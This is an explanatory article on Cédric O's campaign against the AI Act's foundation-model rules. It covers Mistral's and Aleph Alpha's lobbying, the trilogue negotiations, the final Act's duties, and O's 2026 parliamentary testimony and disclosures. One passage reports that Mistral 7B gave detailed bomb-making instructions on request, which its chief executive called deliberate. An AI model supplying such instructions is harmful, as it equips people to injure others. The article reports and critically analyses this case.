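# Cédric O's argument that strict AI Act rules would kill European AI champions

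## Who is Cédric O, and which rules was he fighting?

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs from 2019 to 2022 and then helped to found Mistral AI, a Paris company that develops large language models. In 2023 he campaigned against the planned rules for foundation models in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act was then in its last months of negotiation and came into force in August 2024. Foundation models are large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that are trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. O warned that the rules could kill Mistral and leave the field to American and Chinese firms. He wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

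### From the ministry to Mistral

O worked at the aerospace company Safran before he became treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's party for the 2017 presidential campaign. He advised the president and the prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, then was secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). This is the record of a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependencies, at which O testified under oath on 13 May 2026. He told the inquiry that, as secretary of state, he closed the Brussels negotiations on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's laws on online platforms and on the market power of the largest ones. Discussion of the AI Act also began while he was in office.

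In April 2023, eleven months after he left the government, O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consultancy, Nopeunteo. He advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, so every intervention described below falls within his time there. He has since started another company, with about thirty staff, which sells parents educational AI products built on existing models rather than its own.

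### Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023

Most accounts of Mistral list three founders, all researchers: Arthur Mensch from Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix from Meta. They set up the company in April 2023. In June, before Mistral had released any model, investors including the American fund Lightspeed Venture Partners and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt invested €105 million at a valuation of about €240 million.

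Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out on 27 September 2023. It was small compared with its competitors, with 7.3 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), and Mistral released it under an open-source licence that lets anyone use and modify it. A second funding round of €385 million, at a valuation above €2 billion, followed on 10 December. So for most of the dispute, Mistral was a few months old and had one small public model and roughly €100 million.

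Aleph Alpha, the older of the two, was founded in Heidelberg in 2019 and sold language models to companies and public authorities. In early November 2023 it announced a funding package of more than $500 million from a group that included Bosch and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) names Aleph Alpha and Mistral as the companies that most feared excessive regulation.

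### A law about uses meets a general-purpose technology

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft took a "risk-based approach", in which the rules for a system depended on how dangerous its use was, whatever model it was built on. A few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, would be banned. High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, would require testing, documentation and human oversight. Most other software would face light requirements or none.

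The first versions of the act put no duties on foundation models, partly because few people in Brussels were thinking about them, according to *Regulating Foundation Models and Generative AI* by the compliance company Holistic AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the gap became hard to ignore. The same model can write a poem, summarise a medical file or rank job applicants, and its developer does not decide which. A small firm that turned such a model into a recruitment tool would bear the high-risk duties. To meet them, it would need to know what data went into the model and how the model performed in tests, but the draft did not require the developer to share that information.

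Both of the EU's lawmaking bodies tried to fix this. The Council of the European Union, which represents member states' governments, added an Article 4b on general-purpose AI systems. The European Parliament wrote a new Article 28b on foundation models, and this was the version O objected to. According to an official Council note, both articles were meant to divide responsibility more fairly between those who build a model and those who build on it.

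### What Parliament's text required

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It defined a foundation model as one that was trained on broad data, produced general output and could be adapted to many tasks, according to the law firm CMS's *AI Act* (2023). The definition set no minimum for size or number of users and did not mention how the model was used.

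The day after the vote, a group at Stanford University published an analysis of the text, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). They counted 22 requirements on developers, most of them from Article 28b and an annex on registration. They quote the provisions one by one in an accompanying file, *Methodology*.

| Provision | What the developer would have had to do |
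|---|---|
| Art. 28b(1), market access | Comply before release, whether the model stood alone, sat inside a product, ran as a paid service or carried an open-source licence |
| Art. 28b(2)(a), risks | Manage foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law; explain any risk that remained |
| Art. 28b(2)(b), data | Use only datasets under proper governance, after checking the sources for suitability and bias |
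| Art. 28b(2)(c), performance and safety | Reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and assess them through extensive testing and evaluations involving independent experts |
| Art. 28b(2)(d), energy | Apply standards for saving energy and resources once these existed; make consumption measurable |
| Art. 28b(2)(e), downstream firms | Supply the technical documents that companies building on the model needed for their own compliance |
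| Art. 28b(2)(f), quality | Run a quality management system that documented compliance |
| Art. 28b(2)(g) and Annex VIII, registration | Enter the model in a public EU database, with its data sources, computing power, training time, capabilities, limits and test results |
| Art. 28b(3), records | Keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years |
| Art. 28b(4), generative models only | Disclose that users were dealing with AI; build in safeguards against illegal content; publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training |

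Some of these were disclosure duties that a competent team could meet in days. Others were open-ended. For example, nobody had yet settled what level of predictability was appropriate for a language model or how to measure it, and the text left both questions to later standards and guidance.

The first row mattered particularly to a company with Mistral's plans. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary of the vote mentions exemptions for research and for AI components under open-source licences, but Article 28b's duties expressly applied to developers who released foundation models under such licences.

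Bommasani and colleagues also measured how far developers were from complying. They took the 12 requirements that an outsider could check from public information and scored ten developers from 0 to 4 on each, for a maximum of 48. Only the Hugging Face/BigScience project reached 75 per cent. Three developers scored below 25 per cent: Aleph Alpha, the Israeli company AI21 Labs and the American company Anthropic. Mistral, which was two months old and had no model yet, was not in the sample. The Stanford group thought the 12 requirements were achievable, since a developer that matched the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each would have scored 42. But they said their selection left out some of the most substantive duties and so understated the difficulty of meeting all 22.

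### The tiered approach

Parliament's position was its starting point for the trilogue, the closed negotiations in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a law's final text. Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and negotiated for the member states.

By the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the negotiators seemed close to a compromise, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update latest developments and potential roadblocks ahead* (2023). Under this tiered approach, all developers of foundation models would have had some basic transparency and documentation duties, and the heaviest duties would have applied only to developers of the most powerful models, which the drafts called "high-impact". According to Taylor Wessing (2023), a provider whose customers used its general-purpose system for high-risk purposes would also have had to specify the possible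 high-risk uses and give those customers the information they needed to comply.

The plan that the Spanish presidency put forward on 7 November differed from Parliament's text mainly in making a model's obligations depend on how powerful it was. Parliament's Article 28b placed the same obligations on a start-up's first model and OpenAI's largest one, including evaluation with independent experts. The presidency's plan applied adversarial testing by "red teams" (testers who act as attackers) to high-impact models, according to the summary in the law firm Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023).

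The Spanish plan would also have changed enforcement. Parliament's text relied on national authorities, with a new EU office to coordinate them. The Spanish plan gave the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce some of the foundation-model duties, including the power to demand access to a model.

This looks like the milder regime for a developer of Mistral's size in October 2023, since a model with 7.3 billion parameters was unlikely to fall in the top tier. But the regime still attached duties to a model before anyone had put it to a particular use, which O opposed on principle.

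### From the open letter to the walkout

O's first large public move was a letter published on 30 June 2023, sixteen days after Parliament's vote. It asked the EU institutions to revise the draft, and more than 150 executives signed it, according to Fortune (2023). O had organised it with Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, a founding partner of the investment firm La Famiglia, and René Obermann, the chairman of Airbus. He told Reuters that the letter was aimed mainly at Parliament's version.

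The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* ends with a list of signatories, with columns for institution and position. Mensch, Lample and Lacroix signed for Mistral AI, and nobody signed for Aleph Alpha. O's institution is blank, and his position reads "Former Secretary of State in charge of digital, France". By then he had been a shareholder and adviser of Mistral for about two months.

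In 2026, O told the Assemblée nationale that the provisions he had publicly criticised entered the AI Act in September 2023. That cannot be true of all of them, because Parliament adopted Article 28b in June 2023 and O organised his letter against it the same month. He may have meant the idea of grading models by their power, which was the main target of his testimony and became prominent in autumn 2023.

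In October 2023 Sifted, a news site that covers European start-ups, reported O's warning that the act could kill Mistral. That same month, negotiators in the trilogue were working out the tiered compromise.

It came apart in the second week of November. On 9 November, two days after the Spanish plan, several governments used a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group to oppose any regulation of foundation models. Germany, France and Italy were the weightiest of them. The next day, Friday 10 November, negotiators met for a technical trilogue on exactly this subject, and Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. (Taylor Wessing runs the two meetings together and puts the walkout on the 9th.)

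Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, was among those who left. He said the following week that on that Friday he would have put the act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%". According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, France and Germany had led the resistance, arguing that the proposed rules would hurt domestic companies such as Mistral.

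## What did he argue, and does the case for regulating uses hold?

O's argument has five steps. Most of them appear in the June 2023 open letter *Artificial Intelligence*, but he signed it with others, so its wording is not his alone. His own words come from brief remarks to Reuters and Sifted in 2023 and from his much longer sworn testimony of May 2026, when he no longer advised Mistral and knew the final law.

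1. The most powerful models will decide economic and cultural power. This step comes from the letter. Its signatories compared generative AI to the internet and the silicon chip and expected the states with the strongest language models to gain "a decisive competitive advantage". They also thought such models would replace search engines, become people's daily assistants and so shape culture. In 2026 O made his own comparison, with steam power and electricity.
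2. Europe therefore needs its own makers of such models. The signatories wrote that Europe could not afford to stay on the sidelines. O went further in 2026, when he told the inquiry that nobody would defend European values without truly European companies, because regulation always arrives too late.
3. Rules on models impose costs and liability whatever the use. This was the letter's main complaint about Parliament's text, and O made it in his own name too. He told Reuters in June 2023 that Parliament had moved "from a risk-based approach to a technology-based approach".
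4. Young European firms bear these burdens worse than American giants. The letter does not contain this step. Its signatories, who included the heads of Siemens and Renault, complained of costs for all companies that develop or use the systems. The comparison with the giants came from Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose case Taylor Wessing summarised in November 2023: American firms already led in computing power, money, data and talent, and regulation would slow the Europeans just as they were catching up. O made a related point in 2026, when he said that compliance was no problem for a company as well funded as Mistral but was one for small new firms.
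5. So the rules hand the field to American and Chinese firms. O's warning to Sifted that the act could kill Mistral is the bluntest version. The letter's signatories predicted that companies would move abroad, investors would withdraw and a productivity gap would open across the Atlantic. They did not mention China, which does appear in Taylor Wessing's summary.

### Which steps carry the weight

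The fourth step matters most. Parliament's rules would have bound any developer that put a foundation model on the European market, so OpenAI and Google would have faced them too. The same rules would hurt European firms more only if those firms were smaller or depended more on European customers. Georg Ringe, a professor of corporate law at the University of Hamburg, thought size would make the difference. He told Fortune that companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers", while start-ups might think twice about doing anything, or about doing it in Europe.

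But this is an argument for sparing small developers, which lawmakers could do without giving up rules on models. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, answered O by name in *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People* (2023), arguing that the tiered approach already let challengers to the largest AI companies emerge without onerous restrictions. O's argument also depends on compliance costs being large, but an estimate on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) put them at roughly 1 per cent of development costs for models below the level of GPT-4.

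The second step is open to a different objection. Europe may need control over important technology without needing to make the largest models itself. Le Picard (2025), writing for the French institute of international relations, Ifri, argued that Europe's opportunity now lay in adapting models to the needs of particular industries. Europe has industrial and regulatory expertise there, and the fierce competition among American model makers works in its favour. On this view, the companies most worth protecting are those that build on models, and their interests in this dispute differed from Mistral's.

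Later events give O's side some support. He told the inquiry in May 2026 that the American government could decide tomorrow to switch off the lights. The following month the United States temporarily restricted access to several of Anthropic's most advanced models, White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. European alternatives are more valuable if firms that adapt someone else's model can lose access to it. This does not show whether the 2023 rules would have prevented those alternatives from emerging.

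### What he means by sovereignty

O told the Assemblée nationale that no country is self-sufficient in technology and that Europe should aim for balance rather than try to make everything itself. He noted that the Assemblée itself used Zoom, an American video service. He saw this as a problem only when Europeans had no alternative and Americans did not need European tools in return. He said Americans still depend on Europe for the chipmaking machines built by the Dutch company ASML and for 5G networks, which have no American supplier.

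He was worried about the position of European firms before he joined Mistral. In February 2022, as minister, he presented France's digital priorities to a European Parliament committee. Agence Europe's *AI, French Presidency of EU Council wants to avoid risk of crowding* reported that he did not want European companies' AI systems to be crowded out.

By this definition a company can be European and still take foreign money. O pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg owns about a fifth of Facebook's parent company and nobody doubts who controls it. Still, he called money the first obstacle to European sovereignty. A good team can raise €10 million to €30 million in Europe fairly easily, he said, but less capital is available when the company needs to grow. He added that this problem would remain even if everything else were perfect.

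That admission weakens the fifth step. If European firms would struggle to raise capital even under ideal rules, then regulation is at most one cause of their weakness, and O himself does not rank it first. He did list legislation as another lever, arguing that European lawmakers start from the risks of an innovation and that nobody would have built aircraft or railways if the safety standards had come first.

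### What he wanted instead

In 2026 O said he would accept strict duties for AI used in a risky field, or for a company with so many users that it had become a structural part of the market. The Digital Services Act also uses the number of users to single out the biggest online platforms. O objected to duties triggered by the technology itself, whatever the size of the company.

Cédric O's new company sells AI products for children's education. He told the inquiry that he regretted the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties, including those that protect children. He said the duties were bad for his business, but that it was normal for them to apply.

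Counting users is not quite the same as regulating uses, since a chatbot with a hundred million users may do nothing that the law calls high-risk. But a user threshold fits the fourth step of his argument well, because it would apply to OpenAI long before it applied to a start-up. The final AI Act also contains something similar. Current and former EU lawmakers pointed out in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, that a model can count as a systemic risk because of either its capabilities or its reach. So O was only partly right when he told the inquiry that the Act looks at technology and not at actors.

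The June 2023 letter is less radical than its reputation suggests. Its signatories accepted an "undeniable need for proper regulation" and listed three requirements "that must be enforced": a duty of care in developing models, standard labels on AI-generated content, and safety tests before new models are introduced. They objected to writing detailed rules into law when so little was known about the real risks or even the business model. They wanted the law to state broad principles, and an EU expert body to apply and adapt them in dialogue with industry. They also asked for a binding framework shared with the United States.

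Two of the letter's three requirements are rules on models. The developer must pass a safety test before release, when no one has yet chosen a use for the model, and this is the feature of Parliament's text that O criticised. The letter therefore supports flexible rules on models much better than it supports having none. Dragoş Tudorache, who helped to lead Parliament's work on the act, told Reuters that the letter's suggestions were already in the draft. He overstated the match, since the draft had no expert body with the freedom the signatories wanted, but the two sides were closer in June than their public statements suggested.

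By November the position had hardened, and France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves, with binding rules only for high-risk applications. For example, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, Aleph Alpha had asked for the same division in lobbying papers that campaigners obtained.

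### Hammers and programming languages

O explained the principle to the inquiry with an example he credited to Luc Julia, a French computer scientist who had also signed the letter. He said there are no regulations on hammers, but you are not allowed to hit someone with one.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had made the comparison with software in November 2023. In a statement reproduced on Willison's blog (2023), he argued that people can write malware in the programming language C, and that the law responds by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating C. He held that language models are a more abstract way of programming a computer and that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

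People with no stake in Mistral held similar views. In a post that Willison also reproduced, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, said that reckless applications and monopolies might need regulation, but he compared limits on a model's size or computing power to limits on the number of transistors in a chip. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay from the research group fast.ai, opposed rules on development because they could concentrate a very powerful technology in a few hands, with effects that might be impossible to undo.

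Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, immediately replied to O that a hammer does not decide where you strike, whereas algorithms choose what people see. Her example was online platforms, whose recommendation systems differ from a language model that responds only when prompted. Her reply still has some force against Mensch's version, because a C program carries out instructions that a programmer wrote, but a language model's answers depend on what it learned in training. Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and eleven other specialists wrote in *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position* (2023) that even a language model's designers do not understand precisely how it works.

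The hammer comparison also leaves out part of the law on hammers. EU product-safety law requires manufacturers to sell only safe consumer products, and a manufacturer may have to pay damages if a hammer's head flies off and injures someone. The law therefore already holds users responsible for misuse and manufacturers responsible for defects. O's analogy works for misuse, but it gives no reason to excuse a developer from looking for defects in its own model.

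Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, shows how hard it can be to draw that line. According to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023), it gave detailed instructions for making a bomb when asked, while ChatGPT and Meta's Llama refused. Mensch replied that this "was not a mistake". He thought the safest method was to build a model that could answer anything and then tell it what not to answer. In his view, application makers were responsible for safe distribution, though companies like Mistral should supply the tools for restricting a model.

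This division of labour makes sense for a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot, since the bank knows what its chatbot should refuse. It does little about someone who downloads the model because it answers the question about bombs. That person is also the application maker and will not add a filter. The criminal law still applies to whatever they do next, but only the developer could have acted beforehand. How much this matters depends on how much more the model helps than a search engine would, and in 2023 people disagreed sharply about that.

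### A hiring tool under each regime

A hypothetical company with ten employees builds a tool that ranks job applicants, using a large developer's model through a paid online service. Tests reveal a defect in the tool, which ranks people with career breaks below equally qualified people without them. This hurts mothers in particular.

If the law regulates only uses, the small company bears all the high-risk duties. It can rewrite its instructions to the model, remove dates from the CVs or have a recruiter check each ranking, but it cannot inspect the data from which the model learned the pattern. If its repairs fail, it can try another model, give up the product or ask the developer for help, though a developer with millions of customers has little reason to answer.

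Parliament's text would have kept all of those duties for the company, but it would also have required the developer to check its data sources for bias, test the model with independent experts and supply the technical documents the company needed. The company would have started with more information, and the authorities could have turned to the developer if the fault lay in the model. The drawback, which O complained about, is that the developer would have had to do all this even if no customer ever used the model for hiring.

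The tiered compromise of October 2023 would have given the company much of what it lacked, because the developer would still have had to share information with it. The developer would have faced the heavier duties only if its model was among the most powerful.

The case for a use-based law is stronger if the company builds on an open model such as Mistral 7B, because the company can study the model directly and retrain it, which Mistral presented as a selling point. But retraining takes skill and money, and a copy of the model does not come with a list of its training data.

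Bengio and colleagues based their main objection on such cases. They wrote that putting almost the whole burden on companies that build on foundation models would be neither fair nor desirable, and would harm European industry, which might be left solely responsible for the unreliability of other people's models. Kaljulaid made the same point about start-ups, which have "neither the ability nor the resources to change the underlying models". She cited the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association with 45,000 business members, which wanted the law to cover foundation models.

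O's fourth step therefore counts against his conclusion. If small firms are the least able to pay for compliance, a law that leaves each of them to investigate a model separately is a poor way to help them, since the developer can test its data once for everybody. O could answer that customers can demand documents and guarantees by contract, and that a developer who refuses will lose business. That may work for Airbus, but a company with ten employees has much less bargaining power.

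The objection supports only some of the duties in Parliament's text. It justifies sharing information with customers and testing for faults that only the developer can find or repair. It gives little reason for measuring energy consumption or entering every model in a public database, so those duties need a separate justification. Use-based rules are also appropriate where the danger depends on the setting. For example, a summary that is harmless in a book club may be dangerous in a hospital. The April 2021 draft already contained such rules, and neither Parliament nor its supporters wanted to remove them, so the dispute was over whether they were enough.

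### His 2026 account and the record

In his testimony, O got several parts of the dispute's history wrong. He said that after Elon Musk's letter on the risks of AI, the Commission woke up and decided it urgently had to regulate large models. He apparently meant the March 2023 letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. But the Council had added general-purpose systems to its text in November 2022, as Bengio and colleagues recalled, and it was Parliament that wrote the foundation-model rules of June 2023.

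The letter contradicts his claim that the disputed provisions date from September 2023. In June of that year, its signatories objected that Parliament's version would regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases". He made the same objection to the inquiry three years later.

His complaint about haste has better support. Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's original draft, said in September 2025 that solid laws do not come about "under the influence of alarmism and time pressure", in an interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*

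O made a more important error about the compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which the final Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. He told the inquiry that above a certain level "you have to request an authorisation", but the Act does not require developers to get permission to train or release a model above the threshold. Under Article 52, a developer whose model reaches the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations) must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

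A permit would let officials hold up a start-up before it had a product, whereas a notification requires only a letter and some calculations. The duties that follow are heavier, because the developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna noted in a debate that from 2 August 2026 the Commission would be able to demand transparency and risk-reduction measures, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal, but this power does not mean that every developer must obtain a licence.

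One of O's examples fails for a similar reason. He complained that Europe regulates computing power whether the national weather service uses it to study clouds or it serves cat videos. Parliament's definition and the final Act's both cover only models that can perform many different tasks. A model that only forecasts the weather falls outside both definitions, however much computation went into it. If the weather service used a general-purpose model instead, the duties for such models would normally fall on its developer.

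Chatelain asked him which articles caused the trouble, and he could not remember. He described a lot of paperwork and money spent on lawyers, and later called at least part of the Act "navigable". When she suggested that a model's power determines what it can do, he replied that this made little sense if the model's uses carried no risk. He also expected small companies to find it increasingly easy to train very powerful models. If he is right, a fixed compute threshold will cover more of the start-ups he wants to protect, but more people will also be able to build the kind of models the threshold was meant to bring under oversight.

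## How far did he change the law, and whose interest did he serve?

About ten days after blocking the tiered approach, France, Germany and Italy put forward an alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", or informal diplomatic proposal. According to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the governments accepted that AI systems needed comprehensive regulation but, like O, placed the risk in the application of AI rather than in the technology.

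France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, which briefly describe what a model can do and how its makers tested it. A European body would draw up guidelines, and a company could face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*.

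The three governments went against O's reasoning on one point. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they rejected an earlier proposal that would have bound only the largest providers, most of them American, and spared the small European firms he said he was protecting. They thought customers might trust European providers less if those providers were exempt.

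Parliament insisted on binding rules in the law itself. The Commission then offered a compromise that kept the tiers but lightened the duties. Taylor Wessing reported in late November that this text had become the basis for the talks. The two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of negotiation.

### What the final Act requires

The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and regulates "general-purpose AI models". Article 53 requires every developer of such a model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models that pose a systemic risk.

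| Subject | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, all general-purpose models | Final Act, added for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Manage foreseeable risks | No duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
| Testing | Extensive, with independent experts | Document the tests and their results | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks |
| Training data | Use only governed datasets checked for bias | Document sources and bias checks; publish a summary | Nothing further |
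| Firms building on the model | Supply documents | Supply documents | Nothing further |
| Energy | Measure and save | Document known or estimated use | Nothing further |
| Public registration | Every model | None | Commission publishes a list |
| Open licences | No exemption | No documentation duties; copyright policy and summary remain | No exemption |

A company like Mistral in autumn 2023 gained a lot from these changes. Mistral 7B had an open licence, so under the final rules Mistral would have needed only a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training content. The model was also far below the compute threshold for systemic risk, which is 10^25 operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Mistral 7B, with 7.3 billion parameters, would have had to process about 230 trillion tokens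 to reach the threshold. Meta trained Llama 2, a leading open model of that year, on 2 trillion tokens.

Yet O lost on the principle that the law should regulate uses rather than technology. A developer owes the four basic duties before anyone has chosen a use for the model, and the threshold in training computation is a rule on the technology itself. The three governments did not get self-regulation either. The Act keeps codes of practice as a way for developers to show that they comply, but the duties themselves are law, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

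The comparison with Parliament's text also overstates the effect of the November 2023 campaign. Most of the relief for small developers was already in the tiered compromise of October, before the three governments rebelled. At most, the rebellion accounts for the difference between that compromise and the final text. That difference includes whatever the Commission trimmed in late November and perhaps the relief for open models.

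### How much of this was his doing?

The evidence for O's influence is mostly evidence of access. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) credits him with an "outsized role" in shaping the French position, at a time when Mistral had 22 employees. Mistral's representatives met Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department, just over two months after the company was founded. They also dined with President Macron at the Élysée. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and Macron had announced a measure based on it the next.

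Polu was describing his own advice, though, and the campaigners do not say that O took part in the talks. The president's office probably listened to O, who had spent years as Macron's adviser and minister, but no published document shows that the French position changed because of what he said.

Aleph Alpha also lobbied the German government. By the same group's count, it had twelve meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire government as a guest at the cabinet's August retreat. The economy ministry had already recommended, in an internal memo of April 2023, making itself "visible" in AI because of the press coverage. Italy signed the joint paper although it had no similarly prominent model developer to protect, which suggests that the governments had their own industrial aims.

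These allies mattered because even a French government wholly persuaded by O could not have stopped the text alone. A blocking minority in the Council requires at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population.

The largest American companies had been making the same case for longer. In March 2023, a month before Mistral was founded, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not … the technology", according to minutes quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. In September, Google wrote that the law should cover only the most capable models, and only when customers deployed them for high-risk uses.

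These companies also had far more staff for lobbying. Meta sent member states a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. The group counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. The final Act does not oblige any developer to use independent experts. Microsoft, which had asked governments to delete the references to them from Parliament's text, contributed at least as much to that result as Mistral did.

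Ministers who would have been embarrassed to weaken a law for Microsoft could defend Mistral, a young French company, and O could explain its case in terms familiar to government. He wrote that the rules on foundation models were a de facto ban on European language models. His advocacy for the company probably made France's opposition to the rules louder and easier to defend in public. He is much less likely to have created that opposition, since France wanted a national AI industry before he joined Mistral.

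### The money and the charge

According to French press reports, O paid €176 for his Mistral shares, which were worth about €23 million in December 2023. Investors had just valued the company at more than €2 billion, so his stake would have been roughly 1 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the shares had "reportedly earned him" the €23 million, but this was a paper value that O could turn into money only by finding a buyer.

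Several people concluded that O was serving Mistral's interests. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the March 2023 pause letter, attacked him on X. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the AI Act, said that Mistral was not defending the general interest. French senators also criticised O.

Breton's remark is true of most companies that lobby, and it does not settle whether Parliament's text was good. O's financial interest is a reason to check his claim that small developers would struggle with Article 28b, but it does not refute the claim. It is also a reason not to take his word for things that outsiders could not verify, such as what compliance would cost Mistral or whether the company would survive it.

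Disclosure also matters, and O's was uneven. His role at Mistral was public knowledge, and the press usually mentioned it. But he signed the June 2023 letter only as a former secretary of state. At the start of the 2026 hearing, the chair asked him to declare any interest that might influence his statements. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, he mentioned co-founding Mistral but did not say whether he still owned shares in it.

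Szczepanski (2026), in *The Cédric O vs. Bertrand Burgalat Trial*, reports that O sued one critic, Bertrand Burgalat, for defamation over remarks on the channel BFM Business. Burgalat was the president of SNEP, a French record-industry association. The Paris criminal court acquitted him on 27 March 2026. Under French law, a defendant can win a defamation case by proving good faith, so the acquittal does not by itself establish that the remarks were true.

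### What the transparency authority barred

A more precise accusation is that O broke the conditions on which he left government. The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP) reviews former ministers' moves into private business and can block them. According to Observatoire des multinationales' *Portes tournantes*, it refused to let O join the technology company Atos because the administration he had led had supported the company.

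It did allow his consultancy. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that HATVP had forbidden him to lobby former colleagues or to own shares in technology companies. The second half of that is wrong. In HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022), the conditions were narrower:

- He could not work for, advise or invest in a company that he had supervised, contracted with or taken decisions about as a minister in the previous three years.
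- He could not work for or lobby the ministries for the economy, finance, local government and digital affairs until 20 May 2025. For the ministry of public accounts the ban ended on 6 July 2023.
- He could not lobby serving ministers who had been in government with him, or certain former advisers who still held public posts, for three years after their working relationship ended.

HATVP also suggested that he consult it before taking a client or a stake in the digital sector during those three years, but it required him to submit a new application for any new professional activity.

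The first condition does not seem to apply to Mistral, which did not exist when O was a minister. HATVP likewise reasoned that he could not have taken official decisions about his consultancy, because it did not exist yet. It is less clear whether co-founding Mistral was a new activity that needed its own application or ordinary business for the consultancy, which HATVP had already cleared.

The lobbying bans are a bigger problem for him. They covered the ministries that handled the AI Act in Paris throughout his time at Mistral. They did not name the president's office or the EU institutions, so an open letter to Brussels, an interview with Sifted or a conversation with Macron would not have breached them.

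It is unclear whether O breached the ban on approaching former colleagues by joining the government's committee on generative AI. Élisabeth Borne set up the committee as prime minister in 2023, and its members included Mensch and people from Google and Meta. The ban applied to Borne because she had been labour minister while O was in office. But accepting a prime minister's invitation is not obviously the same as approaching her, and the seat let him present his views to the government without having to lobby.

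Proving a breach would require evidence that O contacted one of the listed ministries or people on Mistral's behalf. HATVP confirmed in June 2024 that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*. An open file is not a finding against him, and HATVP does not appear to have announced an outcome.

### Did he change his mind?

Critics also accuse O of reversing his position once he had shares to protect. They cite a remark he made as a minister in 2022, when he said at a technology conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He added that if this meant a different framework in the United States and the EU, he "would go for that". Corporate Europe Observatory, which quotes the remark, calls his views then "completely different".

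The group presents the remark as a call for a separate European framework for AI, but it gives neither the exact date nor the question he was answering, and the quoted words do not mention AI. Even if he was talking about AI, the remark is more consistent with his later position than the critics allow. The Commission's draft at the time regulated uses of AI, and O told the inquiry in 2026 that the original version was "very balanced". He could have wanted more regulation of uses in 2022 and opposed duties on models a year later without contradicting himself.

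In 2026, Chatelain suggested to O that his position had shifted between the ministry and Mistral. O answered under oath that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one iota), and offered to send her quotations to prove it.

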